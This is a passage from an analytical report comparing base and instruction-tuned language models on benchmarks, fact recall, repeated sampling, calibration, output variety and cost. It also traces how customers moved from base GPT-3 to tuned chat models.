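Two of the three base models beat their official tuned versions. This is the best result for the strong reading in any comparison of general assistants, but the scale was too easy to separate good models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.75 and GPT-4 scored 4.80, though GPT-4 was clearly more capable. Lin and colleagues had also modelled the examples on the habits of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so these judges were scoring imitations of their own style, and a customer in 2021 would have had no such assistant to copy. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning rather than URIAL.

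In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on more models with a harder test, MT-Bench. Each item is a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. OpenAI gave the researchers access to the GPT-4 base model.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: tuned |
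|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's first answers beat those of the tuned model only for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned model's first answers improved by 1.6 points and the prompted base model's by 0.1.

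The GPT-4 row is especially useful because OpenAI's customers could never make this comparison themselves. The prompted base model was a point behind on first answers and four points behind on follow-ups. GPT-4 was judging its own answers, which may have widened the gap, and the follow-up scores are low partly because the prompt's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and a further variation brought it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. They did not report results for a two-turn prompt with GPT-4.

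Adding examples raised first-answer scores, but they levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, about two-thirds of the way to the tuned model's 8.27. However, they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, and the gain was smaller and less consistent on a second test.

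Much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature to zero and used a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared. With those settings, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the unprompted model did much worse, while the tuned model scored about the same whatever the settings, so a customer using a base model has to choose them more carefully.

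Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples. With 3 to 30 examples, prompting Llama-3.1-8B produced better first answers than tuning it. Tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, though it was better for follow-up questions at every number of examples. Prompting a base model was the better choice for a customer with twenty good examples and a task that ends after one answer. OpenAI, by contrast, had thousands of examples and could spread the cost of tuning over many customers.

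### Recalling facts

The clearest recent win for a base model comes from a 2026 competition in recalling facts. Entrants' systems had to list every correct answer to questions such as which countries border a given country, or in which city a person died. Entrants could use models of up to 32 billion parameters, but could not look anything up or train the model further. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missing and wrong answers. Nearly a fifth of the questions had no correct answer, for example because the person was still alive, and only a blank response to these received credit.

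In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) scored 0.684 with the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B and 0.568 with a separate system designed for the tuned version and its chat interface. Apart from a yes-or-no check on possible award winners, they gave the base model unfinished statements to complete instead of questions. To find the area of a Russian lake, for instance, they gave it five sentences stating the areas of other places, then the start of a sixth, "The total area of Vygozero is". The software drew 64 continuations, grouped numbers within 5% of each other, and returned the middle value of the largest group.

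For questions with lists of answers, the system drew up to 256 continuations each and kept the answers that recurred often enough. For a person's city of death, it first drew 16 continuations of a sentence about whether the person was alive or dead, and left the answer blank if all 16 came out as alive. Otherwise, it named a city only if it appeared in at least 40% of 128 continuations. In total, the system drew about 60,000 continuations for 475 questions.

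The two scores come from different systems, so tuning does not account for the whole difference between them. When Khalil and Mourad put the tuned model into the base model's system and changed nothing else, tuning lowered the score by 0.085 points, about three-quarters of the original gap. The drop was the same for the smaller Gemma 3, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. The loss evidently depends on how a company tunes its model. The paper also describes the rival system inconsistently, since it generates many candidate answers according to the appendix but only one according to the limitations section.

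In a preliminary test, Khalil and Mourad asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 for 100 areas, 8 to 12 times each. The base model gave the right answer at least once for 95% of the questions, and the tuned model for 69%. They concluded that the tuned model had forgotten facts, but "forgotten" is probably too strong, because a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will more often than not miss it in 12 attempts. The tuned model may still have contained the facts but produced them too rarely to be of much use.

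Tuned models did slightly better on a different test of knowledge. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) measured models' knowledge of statistics about the American population, such as the share of 16-year-olds who have used marijuana. Base models might be expected to do well at this, since they are trained only to estimate how often things occur in text. The researchers posed each question as multiple choice, compared the model's probabilities for the answers with survey data, and scored the match from 0 (no better than a trivial guess) to 100.

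In all five pairs of models compared, the tuned version did as well as the base version or better on average, although tuning lowered the scores on some tasks, including for Gemma 3. The result is weak evidence of what good prompting could achieve, because the prompts contained no worked examples and a bare multiple-choice question suits a tuned model. All the scores were very low. On one subset of the tasks, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 points, more than the models typically scored.

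### One attempt or many

Khalil and Mourad's test of how often the right answer turns up at least once is a version of *pass@k*, the standard measure for repeated attempts. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the number of attempts, k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on each of 90 problems out of 100 and no chance on the other 10, while a tuned model has a 90% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. The table shows how many problems each would solve on average.

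| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 54 |
| 10 | 36 | 60 |
| 50 | 83 | 60 |

The base model can solve more of the problems, but this helps a customer only if someone can recognise the right answer among 50. A programmer can run each program against a set of tests. Without such tests, software can take the most common answer, as Khalil and Mourad's did for areas. But a right answer that appears 5% of the time is chosen only if no wrong answer appears more often. A customer who wants a story about a frog has to read 50 stories or train a second model to choose among them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

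Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's first attempt at a problem. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, with no human-written answers, by rewarding correct final answers and a set format. During training, its single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 86.7%. This is strong evidence against the idea that rewarding a model for successful reasoning gains little over prompting it to reason as a person would.

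In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. This suggests that the training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

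When k is large, a model can get credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' correct solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, a model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large values of k.

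Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of logic puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This shows that reinforcement learning can do more than reorder answers a model already gives fairly often, though it was not a test of a base model, because the starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning.

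The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an existing ability. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 20% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in ten million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. One might say that training only elicited an existing ability, since the base model could already do every step, but no customer could have elicited it by sampling.

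### Better sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a less crude way to use a base model than drawing many answers and picking one. The method does not require further training or a way to check answers. It uses the probability p that the base model assigns to a whole answer, and tries to draw each answer with a probability proportional to p^4, which strongly favours the answers with the highest p.

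Lowering the temperature sounds similar, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single ending. At a temperature of one-quarter, the software raises each token's probability to the fourth power and picks the first opening 84% of the time. Applying the same power to complete answers picks the second opening more than 99% of the time, because 0.4^4 is far larger than ten times 0.06^4. In a mathematics problem, the first opening might be a tempting first step that leads to many different endings, none of them likely.

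Calculating these probabilities exactly would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible, so Karan and Du approximated them. Their software writes part of an answer, then goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the more likely one. It repeats the rewriting and selection many times as the answer grows.

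With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, the sampling method raised accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems from about 50% to 75%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised it to 79%. On a programming test, the sampling method scored 57% and the trained model 54%, although that model's reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics. The sampling method generated roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

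The method is closely related to RLHF with a penalty, which multiplies a model's probabilities by exp(reward/β). If the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability and β is one-third, the result is p × p^3, or p^4. Karan and Du's sampling therefore approximates the result of penalized reinforcement learning with the base model's confidence as the only reward. It performs nearly as well as training on correct answers, which is good evidence that much of the ability was already in the base model, at least for a small model that had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

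### The growth of reinforcement learning

In 2022 OpenAI argued that tuning mostly unlocks existing abilities. The small amount of computing involved supported this argument, since tuning the largest InstructGPT took about 1.6% as much as pretraining. The argument has become weaker as companies have used more computing for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's figures for R1 imply that the later training took about 5% as many processor-hours as building the base model. In December 2025 the company reported that the later training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI showed charts in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining.

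Training that takes a larger share of computing may not teach the model more. Pretraining gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, the model may write thousands of tokens and learn little more than whether the final answer was right. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, so a company could use a lot of it just to make existing abilities reliable. Still, tuning now uses too much computing for anyone to infer from the amount alone that it adds almost nothing. The premise that pretraining supplies most of the ability is well supported for InstructGPT and the first ChatGPT. For later reasoning models it needs direct evidence, and most of the published comparisons with base models use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

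### What the customer pays

Even where prompting or sampling matches tuning, the customer pays for the extra tokens with every request. The table shows the estimated cost of a 250-token answer to a 20-token request at OpenAI's prices in the spring of 2023 ($20 per million tokens for davinci and text-davinci-003, $2 for gpt-3.5-turbo). The estimates are based on a prompt as long as URIAL's and on a customer who asks for 50 answers paying for the prompt only once.

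| Method | Tokens | Cost in US cents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, request only | 270 | 0.05 |
| text-davinci-003, request only | 270 | 0.5 |
| davinci with a long prompt | 1,281 | 2.6 |
| davinci with a long prompt, 50 answers | 13,531 | 27 |

At the same price per token, davinci costs nearly five times as much as the tuned model with the long prompt, and about 50 times as much with 50 answers. Those 50 answers cost about 500 times as much as one from gpt-3.5-turbo. The long prompt would also take up half the text that davinci could handle at once. Lin and colleagues pointed out that software can process a fixed prompt once and store the result. This helps people who run their own models, but a customer who pays by the token benefits only if the seller lowers the price.

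Sampling also requires work that isn't included in the price of running the model. Khalil and Mourad needed questions with known answers to write their prompts and set their thresholds. They had to reset the thresholds whenever they changed the number of examples or continuations, and design separate checks by hand for deaths and awards. Reasoning models are also expensive to run, since they write out many steps before answering, but the company that trains them does this kind of work once for all its customers.

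The extra computation matters less when answers are short and mistakes are serious. Khalil and Mourad's final system finished the whole test set in a few minutes on two processors because most of its 60,000 continuations were only a few words long.

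## What tuning takes away

Tuning made GPT-3 easier and usually cheaper to use, but some people who knew the base models well thought the tuned ones were dull and repetitive. The writer Janus made this complaint in *Mysteries of mode collapse* in November 2022. Janus worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, at the time and had written a lot of fiction with base models.

### "Are bugs real?"

Janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002, OpenAI's best tuned model at the time. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model almost always replied that there was no one answer, even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Its replies varied so little because it often gave a single token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied widely.

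Janus called this *mode collapse*, a term borrowed from an older kind of image generator that tends to produce only a few kinds of picture. Raising the temperature didn't fix it. The answers hardly changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense. Janus also tried editing an answer partway through, adding that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The model's continuation reflected the new words but ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which left the matter up to the individual.

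Some of this sameness is what customers want. If a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, a base model sampled at random may answer "yes" four times out of five and "no" otherwise, while a good assistant answers "probably" every time. But this doesn't explain the results when Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. Changing the wording changed the most likely number, which usually had a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the model favoured the highest number.

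In one exception, text-davinci-002 spread its choices more evenly than davinci did when Janus made the prompt look like a Python session. The tuned model could still produce varied numbers when Janus used the old technique of imitating a suitable document.

### The correction

Janus first titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". RLHF was a plausible cause because pretraining penalises a model for unjustified confidence, whereas training for reward tends to concentrate its output on a few high-scoring answers. Text-davinci-002 also seemed to Janus to behave more like an agent with a goal than a predictor.

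Then several people told Janus that OpenAI had trained this model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The training data included model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus apologised for spreading the error and recalled discussing the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's paper described InstructGPT as a product of RLHF, and the company used the same name for its commercial models. It mentioned the difference in method only in a note to the January 2022 announcement. A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accused the company of deceit, though the note is at least as strong evidence of poor documentation as of deceit.

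The correction matters for the weak reading because Hubinger and colleagues thought most supervised fine-tuning left a predictor intact, but this model was tuned that way and its behaviour looked unlike a predictor's. The case doesn't settle much, however. Jan Leike said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, probably with very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning may have copied their behaviour.

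When OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, another member of Conjecture repeated some of the tests. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the preference for 97 was gone, and that across several prompts neither the base model nor the tuned ones were consistently more varied. Janus had also complained that text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer by having the narrator walk out. In the new test davinci did much the same. In six of ten continuations somebody left, and in three the text fell into a loop. (The temperature was only 0.3, which encourages both.)

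Gwern Branwen disagreed in the replies. Branwen had spent an evening writing Japanese *waka* verse with text-davinci-003 and got nothing usable, while text-davinci-002 had changed topic and form without difficulty. Branwen suspected that the test measured the wrong thing. It measured how uncertain a model is about the next token, but a model can word each sentence in many ways and still end every story the same way. In an example from OpenAI, a model that had been trained too hard for cheerfulness kept steering its stories to a wedding party. The post's author agreed that variety was hard to measure. An attempt to compare whole answers by meaning had failed because the software rated similar answers as very different.

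Janus was therefore right about how text-davinci-002 behaved but wrong about why. Better evidence had to come from experiments in which researchers knew how each model had been trained.

### Impressions of base GPT-4

Nearly all the evidence on the base version of GPT-4 also comes from user reports. Janus, one of the few outsiders with access, generated four 100-token continuations at a time. Janus often found all four technically correct and insightful, and thought more than half of the rejected text was worth saving. The model could reconstruct ideas from Janus's essays on language models when given only a description of GPT models and a sample of Janus's style.

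Earlier base models would keep going after a confused passage, while base GPT-4 might produce a complaint that the text was gibberish and end the document. It did best with several paragraphs of careful prose, and it also seemed to infer a good deal about the writer from them.

A friend at OpenAI sent the comic writer Simon Rich some of the model's headlines in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, including "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be." Rich thought some were good enough for *The Onion* to print. People also cite the tester Nathan Labenz's account of two months with an early GPT-4, but much of it describes a version that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF to be purely helpful.

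The people who wrote about base GPT-4 were not typical customers, since OpenAI had chosen them or they had friends there. Anyone who tried the model and was bored had little reason to post about it. Janus was exceptionally practised with base models and picked the best continuation at every step, and Rich's friend had presumably picked the best jokes. Their reports are good evidence that the model could write well when a skilled person chose among its outputs, but poor evidence of what it would do for a customer with a fixed prompt. When Zhao and colleagues tested it with a fixed prompt, it scored well below the tuned GPT-4.

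### Exam scores and confidence

OpenAI's own comparison suggests that tuning reduced GPT-4's general ability very little. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the model with RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams.

Larger models seem to lose less accuracy from tuning. Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered its small models' scores on a wide range of tests. Its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Even at 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored lower than its base model on some tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. Still, a customer who went back from a large tuned model to its base would not usually have gained much accuracy.

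What GPT-4 did lose was *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

```
error = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |
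```

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the group's share of correct answers and its average confidence. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right, the error is 0.20. On a set of multiple-choice questions, base GPT-4 had an error of 0.007 and the tuned model 0.074. The average gap between confidence and accuracy had grown from less than one percentage point to more than seven.

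Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the idea to answers in ordinary prose. They sampled many answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer, and took the share in the largest group as the first model's confidence. If a base model put 70% of its probability on one meaning but was right only 60% of the time on such questions, it could predict its training text better by lowering that 70%, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. This reasoning holds only if the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

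The tests covered models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step, presumably because they couldn't predict what answer the reasoning would produce. A customer whose problems were hard enough to need such reasoning would therefore have lost much of the benefit of calibration even with a base model.

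Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, whereas *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning did the harm and RLHF added little. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues found that the reward models they examined gave higher scores to confident answers whatever their quality, which they identified as one likely cause in RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage models to guess.

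Calibration may have the widest commercial use of anything that tuning takes away. An insurer that automates claims, for example, could use it to identify doubtful ones and send them to a person. Khalil and Mourad's fact-recall system also relied on calibration when discarding answers that rarely recurred.

Further training can partly restore the calibration lost in tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model's own correct answers, then reduced its average calibration error to 0.034. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar improvement in a tuned Llama model. A company that needs reliable confidence can do this extra training and keep the assistant. OpenAI did not treat calibration as a selling point in 2023, since its chat interface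 did not return token probabilities for most of that year.

### Random numbers, poems and style

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran the kind of controlled comparison that Janus could not. They compared one base model, Llama 3.1, at two sizes, with four tuned versions. One was Meta's own, and the other three came from Tulu, an openly documented tuning recipe whose developers also published the model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

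The researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The tuned models favoured 7, and Meta's tuned model chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more than any other number, but its answers were much more evenly spread. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly but, like people, tended not to repeat numbers. Truly random lists of this kind most often contain three repeats, as the base model's did, while the tuned models' lists most often contained none.

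West and Potts then had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always acted against its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
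| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

This partly settles the argument about Janus's post. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more predictable, and the later stages, which train on preferences and rewards, made it even more predictable. In practice, this matters little in these games, because real opponents cannot read a model's probabilities and any computer can generate random numbers. It might matter more when a model negotiates on someone's behalf.

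Poetry is closer to something people pay for. In a small contest judged by people, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models wrote more pleasant but less original ones. That may be the right trade for a company whose customers mostly want birthday card verses. West and Potts also mention that the editors of *I Am Code*, a book of poems written by code-davinci-002, thought newer and more heavily tuned models wrote worse poems.

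Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured style without human ratings. They gave models the first 500 words of published English texts and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. They counted 67 grammatical and lexical features, such as past tenses and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six scales, one of which measures how narrative a text is. Because a human author's style also shifts within a text, the researchers compared each model's shift with the shift between the two parts of the original.

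The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human authors, with drift about as large as theirs. Davinci-002, the small base model OpenAI released in 2023, also did well, especially on a scale where most tuned models failed. The task suits a base model because it consists entirely of continuing a document. The tuned models needed an instruction to continue the text. Without one, they tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it.

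The result was the opposite in Czech. The base models repeated themselves or slipped into English, and Claude 3 Opus, a tuned model, produced the best imitation.

### When a small instruction spoils the answer

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, April 2026) reported a weakness that affects more customers. Models answered 40 ordinary requests for explanations, advice and comparisons, then answered each again under a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". GPT-4o saw the two answers side by side and scored how thoroughly each covered the subject.

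All seven tuned models did worse under the restrictions. The average loss ranged from 17% for a Mistral model to 48% for one from Alibaba's Qwen series. GPT-4o mini, the only closed model in the group, lost 31%. The restricted answers that the researchers checked in detail kept about half the facts in the originals. The base versions of three of the models changed much less, and the Qwen base model improved by 7%.

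The percentages make tuning look worse than it was, because the tuned models started from much higher scores. The table gives the averages out of 10.

| Model | Tuned, unrestricted | Tuned, restricted | Base, unrestricted | Base, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.89 | 6.59 | 6.36 | 5.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.28 | 6.84 | 6.01 | 5.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.97 | 4.66 | 5.82 | 6.23 |

The judge never compared a tuned answer with a base one, so these scores are only roughly comparable across models. Still, the tuned Llama and Mistral models scored higher with the restriction than their base versions did without it. Only the tuned Qwen model scored lower than its base version. Base models also follow instructions unreliably, and ignoring a ban on commas would not lower a base model's score.

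The tuned models could still write a full answer without commas. When the researchers let them answer freely and then asked for a rewrite that obeyed the restriction, Llama and Mistral kept more than 90% of the original length and Qwen kept 59%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes a model's thoroughness depend on a few familiar layouts and phrases, and that the model gives a short answer when it can't use them.

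Companies give models instructions like these all the time. Asking for a professional tone lowered Llama's scores by 13% and Qwen's by 20%, and telling Qwen to leave out opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" lowered its scores by 40%. Many buyers may never notice, because most tests score each answer separately. When a judge scored Llama's answers that way, the average drop was only 3.5%, compared with 23% when the same judge saw both answers together. A company that does notice can pay for a second pass, which is much easier than rebuilding its product around a base model.

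### Who needs what is lost

Fiction writers have the strongest complaint among ordinary users. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen argues that preference training makes a model's writing sound the same everywhere and cripples creative work. A novelist who asks for ten ways to continue a chapter and gets one idea in ten wordings has lost most of what made the tool useful. There are many such writers, so serving them could support a business. However, they need variety and a wide range of styles, and a developer might supply both by tuning a model for fiction.

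People who use models to simulate human populations need a different kind of variety. If 70% of voters support a policy, about 700 of 1,000 simulated voters should support it, but a model that nearly always gives its most likely answer will have almost all of them do so. Tuned models estimate population statistics about as well as base models do, so for a single question a researcher can ask for the percentage and have ordinary software assign the answers. This doesn't help much with long interviews, where each simulated person needs a consistent voice. Few people run these simulations, though market researchers might pay for a tool that worked.

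Linguists want a record of how people write, so the best base model for them may be an old one. Milička and colleagues believe davinci-002 was the last model in their study whose training data contained no text from other language models. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists prize because it is free of fallout. A newer and more capable base model can't replace it for linguists, and hardly anyone else would pay to keep davinci-002 running.

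Researchers who study tuning need the base and tuned versions of the same model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access their work required. Seven of the 12 said access helped determine which projects they took on, and eight said companies' interfaces lacked crucial information about the models. Bucknall and Trager cite Janus's mistaken explanation as an example of the harm caused by this missing information. In another case, researchers gave up comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether the two had the same base model.

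Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies offer researchers a separate service with token probabilities, old models that stay available after new ones appear, and families of models that differ only in size or tuning. The Codex shutdown had shown the need to keep old models available. They acknowledged that companies had reasons to refuse, including protecting trade secrets and preventing misuse, and suggested giving the most sensitive access only to trusted researchers.

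Few of these researchers were paying customers for the leading models. The review includes 18 papers written solely by academics. Ten of them used only open models, and five used only a company's interface. Open weights suit this work well. West and Potts could separate the effects of different tuning recipes because Meta had published the base model that all the recipes started from.

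## What customers used and why companies withdrew base models

The people with the strongest reasons to want an untuned model were a small part of the market. But many customers used base GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, partly because OpenAI sold little else.

### GPT-3's first customers

In March 2021, nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Tens of thousands of developers were building on the model, which generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Most of this activity was probably on base models, though a few customers were already trying the first tuned versions, which OpenAI didn't count separately.

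Viable used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback for other companies, and Fable Studio used it to write dialogue for a character in virtual reality. The search company Algolia used it to find answers in large collections of documents. In a test on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia's system answered complex questions accurately four times as often as BERT, an older Google model. In 2021, GPT-3 was competing with older software of this kind.

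OpenAI also worked to make prompting easier. Its Classifications feature automatically built a few-shot prompt for each new text, using the most similar of the customer's labelled examples. OpenAI wrote that this often matched the best specially trained models. It also published dozens of starter prompts. Prompting still took skill, however. Abran Maldonado, whose company Create Labs worked with many first-time developers, found that the most successful were great communicators who could master the nuances of prompt design.

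The number of words is a poor guide to how much customers spent, because prices differed widely between models. OpenAI estimates that 750 words is about 1,000 tokens, so 4.5 billion words is about 6 billion tokens. At the prices OpenAI (2022) listed for August 2022, that much output would have cost $360,000 a day from davinci, the largest model, but only $4,800 from ada, the smallest. OpenAI didn't say how much of the output came from each model.

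### Half the traffic

Jan Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT just before it became the default in January 2022. This is the most useful market figure for the strong reading, because customers could then choose between base and tuned versions of the same model. Reaching half the traffic within a year is impressive because base GPT-3 was still the default, so customers had to ask for the tuned models. VentureBeat also refers to customers who had "been given access" to InstructGPT, which suggests that some had not.

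The other half stayed with GPT-3. Some had finished products with prompts written for a base model, and others may have been using versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on their own data, so these customers had not necessarily compared the two and preferred GPT-3. Leike gave no breakdown, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many customers were still choosing a base model for new work.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the more aligned models were doing much better. This overstates what was an even split, though the trend favored the more aligned models. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported that test customers much preferred InstructGPT's answers, but this also came from Leike.

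### The other 3%

By July 2023 the chat interface accounted for 97% of what OpenAI called "our API GPT usage". Base models accounted for at most 3%, since the remainder also included several tuned models.

| Interface | Models available on it in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Chat Completions | gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 |
| Completions | GPT-3 base models, older tuned models such as text-davinci-003, and customers' own fine-tuned models |

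OpenAI did not yet let customers fine-tune its chat models, so their custom models all ran on Completions. If OpenAI counted these models, they took up part of the 3%, leaving even less for untuned ones. If it left them out, Completions was busier than the figure suggests. OpenAI could evidently count by model when it wanted to, because the same announcement gives one model's share of a different service, embeddings, as 99.9%. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning for purposes such as search.)

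The announcement also doesn't define "usage", which could mean tokens, requests, customers or money. Counting tokens would favour chat, because a chatbot's software normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If a user asks ten questions and gets ten answers, each 100 tokens long, the conversation contains 2,000 tokens but the model processes 11,000.

Completions models' 3% share of tokens may not have been 3% of revenue, because prices varied by model. If all chat tokens cost $2 per million and all Completions tokens cost $20, Completions would have brought in nearly 24% of the revenue. That is an extreme case, since many customers were using GPT-4, which cost $30 or more per million tokens according to OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023), and some Completions models were cheap.

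Chat's 97% share also doesn't measure how many people switched. Chat could have reached that share without taking a single customer from Completions if its traffic grew to about 32 times that of Completions. Some of the growth clearly came from newcomers. OpenAI had reported tens of thousands of developers in 2021, and in 2023 it counted millions who had asked for access to GPT-4 since March. The share is good evidence that new work went overwhelmingly to chat models, but weaker evidence that davinci's existing customers had abandoned it.

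### Defaults, prices and newer models

Customers had several reasons to choose tuned models even if they didn't care about tuning. Tuned models had been the default since January 2022, and GPT-4 was available only as a tuned chat model. The prices of the alternatives, shown in the table per million tokens, also changed.

| Period | davinci | Tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $60 | $60 (text-davinci-002) |
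| From September 2022 | $20 | $20 (text-davinci-002) |
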